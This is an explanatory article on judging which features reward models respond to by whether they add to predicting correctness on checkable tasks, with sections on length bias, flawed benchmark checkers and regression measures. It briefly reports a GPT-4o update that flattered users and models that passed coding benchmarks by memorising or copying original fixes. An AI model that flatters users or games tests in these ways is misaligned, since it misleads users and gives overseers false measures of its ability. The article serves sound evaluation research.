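# Incremental predictive validity on checkable tasks as a test of reward-model features

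## Reward models and the features they respond to

A reward model is a neural network that takes a question and an answer and returns a number scoring how good the answer is. Developers use these scores to train language models, the programs that write the text in chatbots, and to choose among candidate answers. The scores also vary with properties that nobody set out to reward, such as length, bullet points, hedging, and visible self-checks like "let me verify this". Some of these properties may not deserve to influence the score. One way to tell which do is to test, on tasks with checkable answers such as mathematics problems, whether a property helps predict which answers are correct once the other properties are known.

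### Training on pairs of answers

The training data consist of comparisons. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, describe the usual procedure: people read two responses to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer, following guidelines that the developer has written and that they have to interpret for themselves. The reward model then learns to give the preferred response the higher score. The learning typically rests on a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

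$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{R(x,y_1)}}{e^{R(x,y_1)} + e^{R(x,y_2)}}$$

Here $x$ is the question, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two answers, and $R$ is the score. The left side is the probability that a rater prefers $y_1$, which depends only on the difference between the two scores. If the scores are equal, each answer has an even chance of being preferred. A one-point lead gives the higher-scoring answer about a 73% chance, and a two-point lead gives it about 88%. Training adjusts the network to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible under this formula. Because only the difference matters, adding ten points to every answer to a given question changes none of the probabilities, and a score of 4 means very little on its own.

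The finished reward model stands in for the raters, who could not read every answer that a training run produces. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this process for ChatGPT, which the company trains with a combination of reward signals from several sources. Best-of-N sampling is a simpler use that leaves the language model unchanged. The model writes N answers to a question, and the system keeps the one with the highest score. Developers also use reward models to filter training data (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, *One Bias After Another*, 2026). In all these uses, quirks in the scoring can carry over into the text that people read.

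### How unrequested features get in

A feature is a describable property of an answer. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) formally defines it as a function that assigns a number to each question-answer pair and captures a surface attribute that a person can interpret. The measurements are often crude. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures length by counting characters and the number of paragraphs by counting line breaks. A reward model's sensitivity to a feature is how much its score changes when the feature changes.

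The Bradley-Terry formula has no term for the reason behind a rater's choice. Preference labels record which answer won but not why, and *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) concludes that a reward model can therefore reproduce undesirable tendencies in the judgments without anyone seeing what drives them. Any property that separates winning answers from losing ones in the data will improve the model's fit, whether or not the developer cares about it.

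Sometimes the property is one that raters like. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o after adding a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI concluded that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift. It had released the update in large part because the small group of users who tried it before launch seemed to like it. It began to withdraw the update within days.

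In other cases the property merely accompanied good answers. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces its models' increasing use of goblins and gremlins in metaphors to a reward signal meant to encourage a playful "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, the signal tended to score answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than answers to the same problem without those words. The developers wanted playfulness, and some playful answers happened to mention these creatures. Christian and colleagues had ten open reward models score every token (a word or word fragment) in their vocabularies as an answer to the question of what, in one word, is the greatest thing ever. The models overvalued frequent tokens. Their rankings also differed considerably between models with similar training, sometimes even between two from the same developer, so the features that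 affect one reward model's scores may not affect another's.

Length is the best-studied feature, and it shows that a small regularity in the data can become a large one in the scores. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on three sets of preference pairs: WebGPT, with long answers to general questions and human judgments; Stack, with technical answers from Stack Exchange sites ranked by upvotes; and RLCD, with dialogues whose preference labels come from a language model prompted to write better and worse replies. They counted how often the longer answer was preferred, then sampled eight answers to each prompt and measured the correlation between length and score. They also repeated the training on balanced data, which they made by removing pairs until longer answers were preferred no more often than shorter ones.

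| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer answer preferred in the data | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation of length and score | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| The same after balancing | −0.13 | −0.09 | 0.62 |
| Agreement with preference labels | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| The same after balancing | 52.6% | 61.9% | 73.1% |

On WebGPT, always choosing the longer answer does only slightly better than chance, yet the reward model's scores followed length closely. Singhal and colleagues examined how the models learned and found that they had difficulty with most pairs, giving the two answers similar scores. In most of the pairs that the models separated confidently, the longer answer had won, and when they were confidently wrong, they had usually favored the longer answer, so length was easy for them to learn but other features were not.

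The bottom rows of the table are harder to interpret. When balancing removed the length signal, agreement fell on all three datasets, on WebGPT to little better than guessing. Length may have carried real information about what made an answer good, or only about what raters like. Balancing also discards data, which would reduce accuracy in either case. The figures cannot distinguish these explanations, because "agreement" means agreement with the same preference labels that introduced the length signal.

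These are small models from 2023, and developers have since worked on the problem, but it has mostly changed form rather than disappeared. Fein and colleagues tested five reward models, including one that then led a public ranking, and found length effects in all of them. An older model gave wordy answers higher scores. Several newer models, trained on data curated against wordiness, gave wordy answers lower scores even when the answers were correct. Preference data can show a similar pattern. *UNMASK* (2026) describes an automatic search for features that give away the preferred or rejected answer in RewardBench 2, a set of preference comparisons for testing reward models. In one of the set's six subsets, length and formatting were mainly signs of the rejected answer.

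### Which sensitivities are faults?

Suppose a developer has found that the score rises with length and headings and falls with hedging. The developer still doesn't know which of these effects to correct. An answer to a question about a tax form may be long because it covers the exceptions, or because it restates the question and repeats itself. Singhal and colleagues concede that length "may be a legitimate feature to optimize for", since longer answers can be more informative. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) offers a method for removing the influence of length, but leaves open whether human preferences are independent of it, since people often favour detail and sometimes ask for it.

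The usual definitions of bias do not help much here because they depend on a separate measure of quality. *BiasReducer* (2026) defines length bias as a preference for longer or shorter responses "independent of response quality", and defines hedging bias similarly. For one of its test sets, it uses human preference as the measure of quality. In each pair in that set, one answer is at least 1.3 times as long as the other and at least as heavily formatted, and the human judge chose the shorter one. This is a fair test of whether a reward model prefers longer answers when raters preferred shorter ones, but it cannot show whether the raters' own preference for length or brevity in all the other pairs was sound.

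Automatic methods now produce such lists quickly, which makes the sorting more urgent. *RewardExplainer* (2026) analyzed 50 pairs of answers scored by one reward model and identified six suspected faults. One is redundant elaboration, which few people would defend. Another is quantified uncertainty, such as a numerical estimate of how likely an answer is to be correct. Many designers would want more of these estimates, at least when they are accurate, and a developer who trained away everything on the list would lose them.

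A legitimate feature is one whose influence on the score the designers would endorse on reflection. Reflection matters because a designer who sees that longer answers get higher scores may object at first, then withdraw the objection on learning that the longer answers showed their working. The endorsement may also depend on context. When OpenAI searched its training data for other creature words, it classed raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons with the goblins as verbal tics, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate. For hedging, Fein and colleagues would endorse scores that rank plain correct answers first, then hedged correct, hedged wrong and plain wrong answers, with ties allowed. Contrary to this order, all five of their reward models tended to score plain wrong answers above hedged wrong ones.

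More preference data will not settle which features are legitimate. Lamparth and colleagues explain that many scoring functions fit the same set of comparisons, however large, so a feature with no bearing on quality can look exactly like one that matters. They call a feature spurious if it doesn't change the expected true reward (how good the answer really is) once the question and the answer's other features are known. This criterion is clear, but nobody can observe the true reward of a piece of advice or a poem.

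### A test borrowed from psychology

Checkable tasks let people observe at least part of an answer's quality, because they have an accepted procedure for deciding whether the answer is correct, such as comparing the final number with a known solution, running a program against tests, or looking up a date. (The technical literature usually calls these tasks "verifiable".) The result, normally 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect, is the correctness label. Open-ended tasks, such as advice, conversation or creative writing, have no such procedure. To test a reward model's features, researchers collect many answers to checkable questions, label each one, and measure its features. They then ask how well a given feature predicts the label on its own, which is its predictive validity, and how much it improves a prediction already based on a set of other features, which is its incremental validity.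 Finally, they compare these results with the reward model's sensitivity to the feature. If a feature strongly moves the score but adds nothing to the prediction of correctness, the reward model may be wrong to respond to it. If the feature does add something, there is some reason for it to influence the score, although predicting correctness may not be enough to make a feature legitimate.

The idea of incremental validity comes from psychological testing. *The Incremental Validity of Psychological Testing and Assessment* (Hunsley and Meyer, 2003) credits it to the psychologist Lee Sechrest, who set it out in 1963. In the 1950s, some measurement specialists had begun to ask that new tests for choosing employees improve on the best available methods. Sechrest extended this demand to any test meant for practical use. A test had to predict better than a brief case history, simple biographical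 data and a short interview, as well as better than chance, and preferably better than simpler and cheaper tests too.

A hiring example shows why incremental validity is a demanding requirement. Suppose 200 people apply to a firm, half with good school grades and half with poor ones. Of those with good grades, 70% would do well in the job, compared with 30% of those with poor grades. The firm sets a puzzle test, which 80 of the applicants with good grades pass and only 20 of those with poor grades. Within each group, those who pass are no more likely to do well in the job than those who fail. Overall, though, 62 of the 100 who pass would do well, compared with 38 of the 100 who fail. The test therefore has predictive validity and would be useful to a firm that doesn't know the applicants' grades, but it has no incremental validity for a firm that does.

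Real measures fail in this way too. Hunsley and Meyer describe a study of children's intelligence tests by Watkins and Glutting (2000), who tried to predict achievement in reading and mathematics. A child's average score across the subtests was a significant predictor. Adding how widely the subtest scores scattered did not significantly improve the prediction, but adding the profile's shape (the pattern of high and low subtests) did. Clinicians might have thought scatter and shape equally informative. Such checks were rare for a long time. A 1984 review found only 32 usable studies, and many common measures had never been tested this way. Hunsley and Meyer say that personnel selection made the most progress, partly because it has clearly defined outcomes to predict, such as job success.

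On checkable tasks, we can test a feature that a reward model responds to, such as length, by asking whether it helps predict correctness beyond what we already know about a solution. Long solutions might be right more often only because they show their working. In that case, length adds no predictive information once we know whether a solution shows its working, and a reward model that favors length itself is rewarding the wrong thing. If length still helps predict correctness after we account for shown working, the case for calling it padding is weaker.

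The test is useful because its standard doesn't depend on the raters whose preferences are in question. Raters may favor confident prose or tidy headings, and a reward model trained on their choices will learn to favor them too. Asking the same raters whether headings matter only measures that preference again. On checkable tasks such as arithmetic, developers can check whether an answer is correct regardless of how it is presented, and the result can contradict the raters.

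No published study appears to have run this test in full on a reward model, so the evidence comes from work on its parts, such as the length experiment by Fein and colleagues. For school mathematics problems, they assembled a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length (184 and 171 words on average) and a wordy version of the correct one (477 words). None of the five reward models they tested ranked the two correct versions above the wrong answer equally often. The experiment measures sensitivity to length with correctness held fixed, and the researchers decided in advance that wordiness alone should make no difference. It does not measure whether length predicts correctness among the answers that language models ordinarily write, or whether it still does so when other features are taken into account. Measuring that requires correctness labels for a large number of answers.

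## Where the correctness labels come from

Researchers who need correctness labels usually start from a benchmark, a published set of test questions with a procedure for marking the answers. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) used such benchmarks to build Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), a large collection of labelled answers for measuring how often reward models prefer correct answers. A test of features needs the same kind of data, and any marking errors carry over into its results.

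### From questions to labelled answers

PPE draws on five benchmarks. MMLU-Pro has multiple-choice questions on general knowledge, and GPQA has difficult ones on science. MATH has mathematics problems, MBPP-Plus asks for short Python programs, and IFEval gives instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words. Frick and colleagues picked 500 questions at random from each benchmark, or used them all if there were fewer, and had four language models each answer every question 32 times. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, Google's Gemma-2-9b-it and Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

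Comparing 32 answers to the same question holds difficulty constant while length, layout and correctness still vary. With only one answer per question, long answers might be wrong more often because hard questions call for long answers.

Repeated sampling also produces natural mistakes. Some earlier collections got their wrong answers by altering good ones, and Frick and colleagues objected that this distorts what errors look like. That could be a serious problem for a test of features. If someone asks a model to insert a mistake into a correct solution, and the inserted passage tends to be short and abrupt, then abruptness will predict incorrectness in that dataset and perhaps nowhere else.

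To make the answers vary enough, the researchers also asked the models to reason step by step before answering. They asked for comments explaining each part of the code on MBPP-Plus, where some models wrote nearly the same program every time. This made the programs longer and more diverse, but some of the variation in length on MBPP-Plus therefore comes from how much a model comments when told to, which may have little to do with the length of code that people see in practice.

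After marking the answers, Frick and colleagues threw out every question on which a model's answers were all correct or all incorrect, since no reward model could do better than any other on it. They also dropped questions with under 10% or over 90% correct answers, with exceptions for benchmarks that had very few valid options. Within these limits, a question with 32 answers has at least four correct and four incorrect ones, which gives from 112 pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer to 256 when the split is even. A question with a single wrong answer would give 31 pairs, but that answer would appear in all of them, so any oddity in its style would look like a sign of error.

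From what remained, the researchers drew up to 128 questions per model and benchmark. The finished set has 2,555 questions and 81,760 labelled answers.

### What length alone predicts

To score reward models, Frick and colleagues drew five pairs from each question, each with one correct and one incorrect answer, and counted how often a reward model preferred the correct one. Guessing would give 0.50. They gave the same task to general-purpose chat models acting as judges, and to a baseline that looks only at length. These are some of the results:

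| | Length only | Athene-RM-70B | Claude 3.5 as judge | Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | InternLM2-7B-Reward | Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 0.48 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| MATH | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| GPQA | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| MBPP-Plus | 0.31 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.59 |
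| IFEval | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| Mean | 0.46 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.56 |

The length-only column directly measures the predictive validity of length, once we know whether the baseline picks the longer or the shorter answer. Its name, NaiveVerbosityModel, suggests that it picks the longer one. So do its results on the other half of PPE, which consists of votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers. The baseline agreed with 61% of the votes on English prompts, and LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges* gives 60% for hard prompts. Singhal and colleagues found that raters chose the longer answer at similar rates in their preference data, so a rule that picked the shorter answer would probably have agreed with fewer than half of the votes.

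On that reading, length predicts almost nothing about correctness on four of the five benchmarks. On MBPP-Plus it is a much better predictor, but in the opposite direction from voters' preference for longer answers. The longer program was the correct one in only 31% of pairs, so always choosing the shorter program would be right about 69% of the time if ties are rare. That beats every entry in the MBPP-Plus row except OffsetBias. PPE also reports the area under the ROC curve, which supports this result. This measure is roughly the chance that a correct answer outscores an incorrect one, with ties counting half. The length baseline gets 0.330, and reversing the rule gives 0.670, again behind OffsetBias (0.710) and just ahead of Athene-RM-70B (0.661).

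A developer might give length some reward after seeing only the votes, but penalize it after seeing only the MBPP-Plus labels. The two sets contain different questions, so they don't strictly contradict each other. The labels also don't show why long programs failed. Perhaps a model that has misunderstood the task writes more code, or patches a bad approach with special cases. Some long answers may also have included extra code that caused the checker to reject a correct program.

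When an IFEval instruction is to write at least 300 words, length is part of what makes the answer correct, so a positive result for length would only restate the instruction.

### How the checkers go wrong

For mathematics, checkers usually compare the final answer with a key. Plain text comparison would reject 7/4 when the key has 1¾, so PPE converts both to symbolic form and uses a solver to check whether they are equal. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026), a more recent benchmark for reward models, also matches mathematical answers symbolically. This prevents many false rejections but doesn't help when the program cannot find the answer. PPE's multiple-choice instructions tell the model to finish with the words "the answer is" and a letter in brackets, so a model that reasons correctly but ends differently risks a 0.

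Answer matching can also reward bad reasoning, because it checks only the final answer. Multiple-choice questions are the worst case. If a model works out a four-option question properly in 20% of its attempts and guesses evenly in the rest, it will be correct 40% of the time, and half of those correct answers will be luck. Frick and colleagues introduced their cut-offs partly to avoid lucky guesses, but a question that a model always guesses blindly would be answered correctly about 25% of the time, well inside the 10–90% band. No feature of the reasoning can predict whether a blind guess is correct, so luck may be one reason why the reward models and judges in PPE scored only between 0.53 and 0.63 on GPQA, which has four options per question.

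For code, the usual checker is a set of unit tests, small programs that run the submitted code and check that it does what it should. In principle, they accept a correct program written in any style, but in practice they are often written for one particular solution. SWE-bench Verified, for years a standard benchmark of software engineering, takes real bug reports from open-source Python projects and marks a model's fix with tests that accompanied the original human fix. The model doesn't see these tests. OpenAI commissioned three expert reviews of each of 1,699 candidate problems and kept 500, so the set was carefully vetted.

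OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and the reviewers found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. The audit covered only problems that were difficult for models, so this figure does not describe the whole benchmark, but these roughly 82 flawed problems alone make up 16% of its 500 problems. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct fix need not have. One set of tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the problem description, so a working solution that used another name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behavior that the problem description did not mention. One problem described a single bug in a function for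 finding modular roots, but its tests also covered two other issues that the original programmer had fixed at the same time.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. Investigator agents supervised by researchers judged 27.4% of the tasks to be broken, human engineers judged 34.1% to be broken, and OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30%. This time the audit also found many errors in the other direction, where an incomplete fix could pass because the tests covered too little of the requested feature. This was the engineers' most common complaint, affecting 9.4% of the benchmark, but the agents found it in only 4.1%.

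The headline scores also suggest that some passes are wrong or unearned. If 30% of the tasks are broken, the best models, which pass 80.3%, must be passing broken tasks that make up at least 10% of the benchmark. Some of those passes may come from thin tests and some from memory. OpenAI found that every leading model it examined could reproduce parts of the SWE-bench Verified problems or their original fixes. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible, and on one of them its reasoning included the software version that first introduced a required but undocumented parameter. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the evaluation company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied fixes from the projects' commit histories. In these cases, a label of 1 shows that the code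 passed but is weak evidence of how well the model solved the problem.

Answer keys written by experts in mathematics also contain errors. FrontierMath is a collection of original problems that can take a researcher hours or days to solve. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. By 12 June, it had released an update that addressed errors in 42% of the problems (*FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*). According to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, Epoch found that the corrections raised scores and left the ranking of models broadly similar.

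A stable ranking is less reassuring for a test of features, which compares answers to the same question, than for a comparison of models. If the key is wrong, a right answer gets a 0, and only an answer that repeats the key's mistake gets a 1. PPE's cut-offs remove such a question when hardly any answers match the key. But if many answers share the mistake, perhaps because it is easy to make, the question stays in the benchmark with its labels reversed. A feature such as checking a special case would then appear to make answers worse.

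Answer keys for factual questions can also go out of date. A key written in 2020 would list 82 moons for Saturn, but astronomers have since confirmed more than 200. Under that key, an answer that gives the current number and the date of the count would be marked wrong, while one that gives the old number without qualification would be marked right. With enough outdated keys, stating a date would predict being marked wrong.

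When factual questions don't come with answer options, models answer in sentences, and developers often use another language model to decide whether a sentence agrees with the key. The grader may have preferences of its own. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* finds that language models prefer longer answers when they judge which of two is better. It attributes their verdicts partly to qualities that don't depend on length, such as correctness, and partly to the amount of information in an answer, which does depend on length. Preferences should affect a grader less when it only compares an answer with a key. But if length influences the grader even a little, length will predict its labels, and the test will again be measuring a preference. PPE avoids the problem by using no model graders for its labels.

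### When label error favours a feature

How much harm a labelling error does depends on whether it is related to the feature under test. Let $r_f$ be the share of answers that are really correct among those with feature value $f$ (say, 1 for answers with a boxed result and 0 for answers without one). Let $\alpha_f$ be the share of those correct answers that the checker rejects, and $\beta_f$ the share of incorrect ones that it passes. The share of answers labelled correct is then

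$$P(L=1 \mid f) = (1-\alpha_f)\,r_f + \beta_f\,(1-r_f).$$

If the checker makes mistakes at the same rates with and without the feature, the measured difference between the two groups shrinks by a factor of $1-\alpha-\beta$, where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the two error rates. With 10% errors in each direction, a real difference of 20 percentage points is measured as 16. Researchers would underestimate a useful feature, or miss it in a small sample, but these errors would not make a useless feature look useful as long as the checker is right more often than not.

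Labeling errors that depend on a feature can make the feature appear to predict correctness when it doesn't. Suppose a model writes 1,000 solutions, half of them with the final answer in a box. In each half, 300 of the 500 solutions are correct, so boxing has no connection with correctness. The checker reads every boxed answer, but it fails to find 30% of the unboxed ones and marks them wrong. It therefore labels 300 boxed solutions correct (60%) but only 210 unboxed ones (42%), a difference of 18 percentage points.

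Neither more data nor controls for length or shown working will reveal this mistake. A larger sample only makes the 18 points look more certain, and boxed and unboxed solutions with the same length and working would still get different labels. If the reward model scores boxed answers higher, that preference will pass the test.

Flaws in the code benchmarks could produce the same effect with less obvious features. If tests require a particular function name, following the project's naming conventions will predict a pass. If they check for repairs the user didn't request, doing more than asked will predict a pass, and longer fixes may benefit. Tests that cover too little of the task favour doing less, because a short, incomplete fix gets the same label as a complete one. Length could therefore appear to help or hurt depending on which kind of bad test is more common in a benchmark.

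Dropping questions that a model always fails does not reliably remove these cases. A question is dropped if no answer guesses the hidden function name, but it stays if a quarter of the answers happen to use it. The question then looks ideal because its labels vary, though all of that variation may come from which answers used the name.

A direct safeguard is to have people re-mark a sample of answers and work out the checker's error rates separately for answers with and without the feature. In the boxing example, a reviewer who read 50 unboxed solutions labelled wrong would expect to find about 15 correct ones, since 90 of the 290 are correct, and would find none among the boxed solutions labelled wrong. The sample must also include answers that passed. An audit that starts with problems models fail, as the SWE-bench Verified audit did, is good at finding correct code that the tests reject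 but tends to miss wrong code that they accept. Re-marking difficult tasks is expensive, though OpenAI notes that models now do much of the inspection that used to require people.

### Ceilings and the choice of answering models

Even accurate labels are of little use when nearly all of them are the same. The variance of a 0–1 label is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of correct answers. It is 0.25 when half the answers are correct and about 0.02 when 98% are. With so little variation to explain, a useful feature will look much like a useless one.

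When most answers are correct, the few labeled wrong also have the least reliable labels. Suppose 980 of 1,000 answers are correct, and a checker rejects all 20 wrong answers but also 2% of the correct ones. It will mark about 40 answers wrong, and about half of those will be correct. Anyone looking for the features of wrong answers would largely be studying the checker's mistakes. A similar concern prompted OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and the company wanted to know whether the models or the dataset were responsible for the remaining failures.

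One remedy is to use harder questions. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* says developers were moving from SWE-bench Verified to SWE-Bench Pro because scores on the older benchmark were nearing a ceiling. The move helped only briefly, as the best pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Harder questions are also harder to mark. FrontierMath's problems were attractive because they were difficult, but that difficulty probably also explains why so many errors got past the experts who vetted them.

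The other remedy is to have weaker models answer the questions. They make plenty of mistakes on questions with reliable answer keys, but the results then describe weaker models' mistakes and may not hold for stronger ones. For example, a small model may ramble when it makes an error in a calculation, so orderly headings would be a fair sign that its answer is right. Headings would not help predict correctness for a stronger model that formats its wrong answers as neatly as its right ones.

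PPE shows that the choice of answering model can affect results even among models of roughly similar strength. Averaged over the five benchmarks, the length baseline has an area under the curve of 0.515 on answers by Gemma-2-9b-it, slightly better than chance, and 0.433 on answers by Claude 3 Haiku, where longer answers were more often wrong. The ranking of reward models can also change. Nemotron-4-340B-Reward was better than OffsetBias at recognising correct answers by Llama-3-8B-Instruct (0.658 against 0.583) but worse on answers by Claude 3 Haiku (0.561 against 0.650).

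Some of the difference between Gemma and Claude may come from the questions. Frick and colleagues drew a separate random sample for each answering model and then filtered it by that model's own success rate, so the four models did not answer the same questions. This suits PPE's purpose, since each model gets questions that are neither trivial nor hopeless for it, but it leaves open how much of the difference comes from the way the models write. To find out, researchers would need Gemma and Claude to answer a shared set of questions that each sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong. A developer who plans to train one particular model can more simply sample the answers from that model and collect new ones as it improves.

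## Measuring what one feature adds to the prediction of correctness

A researcher with a set of labelled answers can test a feature by building two predictors of correctness. The first uses only the control features, the properties the researcher wants to hold fixed, such as length and headings. The second adds the feature under test, such as a stated self-check. The researcher trains both on answers to some questions and then has them predict the labels of answers to other questions. If the second predictor does better on these held-out questions, the self-check has incremental validity over length and headings.

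The held-out questions are necessary because adding a feature almost always improves a model's fit to its training data. Even a column of random numbers would seem to help a little. On new questions, the random numbers don't help and usually make the predictions slightly worse.

### A model with an intercept for each question

The standard model for a label with two values is logistic regression, which works with the logarithm of the odds. (An answer with a 75% chance of being correct has odds of 3 to 1.) For answer $j$ to question $i$, the larger model is

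$$\log\frac{P(Y_{ij}=1)}{P(Y_{ij}=0)} = \alpha_i + \beta^\top C_{ij} + \gamma F_{ij}$$

where $Y_{ij}$ is the correctness label, $C_{ij}$ is the list of control features and $F_{ij}$ is the feature under test. The smaller model leaves out the last term, and the researcher fits it from scratch so that the controls can predict as much as they are able to. If $F$ is 1 for answers with a self-check and 0 for the rest, a $\gamma$ of 0.7 means that a self-check roughly doubles the odds. An answer that otherwise had a 50% chance of being correct would have a 67% chance, and one at 90% would move to about 95%.

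The intercept $\alpha_i$ represents how easy question $i$ is for the model that answers it. A hard question has a low intercept, which lowers the prediction for all its answers equally. The coefficients $\beta$ and $\gamma$ therefore come from differences among answers to the same question.

A held-out question has no fitted intercept, but its answers can still be compared with each other. Suppose exactly one of two answers, $a$ and $b$, is correct. The intercept cancels, and the probability that $a$ is the correct one is

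$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-[\beta^\top(C_a-C_b)+\gamma(F_a-F_b)]}}$$

This is the Bradley-Terry formula again, with correctness in place of a rater's preference. Conditional logistic regression extends it to questions with any number of correct and incorrect answers. It also avoids the bias that ordinary logistic regression has when it estimates a separate intercept for every question. That bias roughly doubles the coefficients when each question has only two answers, but it is small with 16 or 32. *Content associations with answer selection and engagement* (2026) uses the conditional method to compare each "best answer" on a supply-chain forum with the other answers in its thread, controlling for length, order of posting and overlap with the nouns in the question.

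### Three measures of gain

Williamson, Gilbert and colleagues (2020), in *A general framework for inference on algorithm-agnostic variable importance*, define a feature's importance as how much worse the best possible predictor performs without it. The definition works with several measures of performance, including the three that researchers would most likely use here.

R-squared is the share of the variation in the labels that the predictions account for:

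$$R^2 = 1-\frac{\sum (y-p)^2}{\sum (y-\bar y)^2}$$

Here $y$ is an answer's label, $p$ is its predicted probability of being correct, and $\bar y$ is the average label. The gain is the larger model's R-squared minus the smaller model's.

Log-likelihood looks at the probability that each model gave to the label that actually occurred. The average gain per answer is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum \log_2\frac{p_{\text{larger}}(y)}{p_{\text{smaller}}(y)}$$

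and with base-2 logarithms its unit is the bit. Someone who had to guess a label with even odds, and then learned it for certain, would gain one bit.

The area under the ROC curve (AUC), which Frick and colleagues reported for reward models, depends only on how often a correct answer gets a higher prediction than an incorrect one. To compare answers within questions, the researcher counts only pairs of answers to the same question. The researcher can also compute R-squared within questions by using each answer's difference from its question's average.

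### An example with 400 answers

Suppose a model writes 400 answers to questions of equal difficulty, so we can safely pool the answers. Of these, 200 are long and 160 contain a self-check.

| | Long | Short | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a self-check | 90 of 120 correct (75%) | 30 of 40 correct (75%) | 120 of 160 (75%) |
| Without a self-check | 32 of 80 correct (40%) | 64 of 160 correct (40%) | 96 of 240 (40%) |
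| All | 122 of 200 (61%) | 94 of 200 (47%) | 216 of 400 (54%) |

The bottom row shows that long answers are correct more often than short ones, by 14 percentage points. This is only because 120 of the 200 long answers contain a self-check, compared with 40 of the 200 short ones. Within each of the two rows above, length makes no difference, so the overall gap is not a reason for a reward model to favour length.

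If these percentages describe the true rates, the measures come out as follows:

| Features used | R-squared | Log-likelihood gain (bits per answer) | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0.500 |
| Length | 0.020 | 0.014 | 0.570 |
| Self-check | 0.118 | 0.088 | 0.669 |
| Both | 0.118 | 0.088 | 0.669 |

Length has some predictive validity but no incremental validity over the self-check. Adding the self-check to length, however, raises R-squared by 0.098, because a self-check is associated with the same 35-point difference in long and short answers.

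Real data can come out differently. *What Do Digital Traces Predict?* (2026) examines students' written responses to online reasoning tasks. The study uses 17 computed properties of the text as controls, subtracts the parts of response length and of the students' scores that these properties predict, and correlates what is left. With this adjustment, the correlation between length and rated coherence barely changed, from 0.338 to 0.337, while the correlation between length and factual correctness rose from 0.11 to 0.16. The study suggests that longer responses covered more of the items on the graders' checklist. If the same held for a chatbot's answers, length would pass the test, though it might fail if the number of facts were added as a control.

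### When the measures disagree

If both predictors are the best possible ones, R-squared, log-likelihood and AUC agree on whether a feature adds anything. They can disagree about how much it adds, and therefore about which of two features matters more. Take 2,000 answers, half of them correct. Forty stop in mid-sentence, and all 40 are wrong. Separately, 1,000 answers have headings, and 57.5% of those are correct, compared with 42.5% of the others. With no controls, to keep the arithmetic simple, the gains are:

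| Feature | R-squared | Log-likelihood gain (bits per answer) | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops in mid-sentence | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.520 |
| Has headings | 0.023 | 0.016 | 0.575 |

The broken-answer feature adds more to log-likelihood than the headings feature does, because log-likelihood heavily rewards confident correct predictions and a broken answer is certainly wrong. The headings feature adds much more to AUC, because neither answer breaks off in 96% of the pairs, and the broken-answer feature can't help rank the answers in those pairs.

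For a reward model, the AUC within questions is probably the most relevant of the three, because both training and best-of-N sampling depend on comparing answers to the same question. Log-likelihood is better for detecting rare features that determine whether an answer is correct when they occur. Plain accuracy, the share of labels that a model guesses correctly, is a poor choice. If 90% of answers with a feature are correct and 60% of those without it are, the best guess is "correct" for every answer, so the feature doesn't improve accuracy, even though its R-squared is 0.12 when half the answers have the feature.

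The general quantity behind the log-likelihood gain is conditional mutual information:

$$I(Y;F\mid C)=\mathbb{E}\left[\log_2\frac{P(Y\mid C,F)}{P(Y\mid C)}\right]$$

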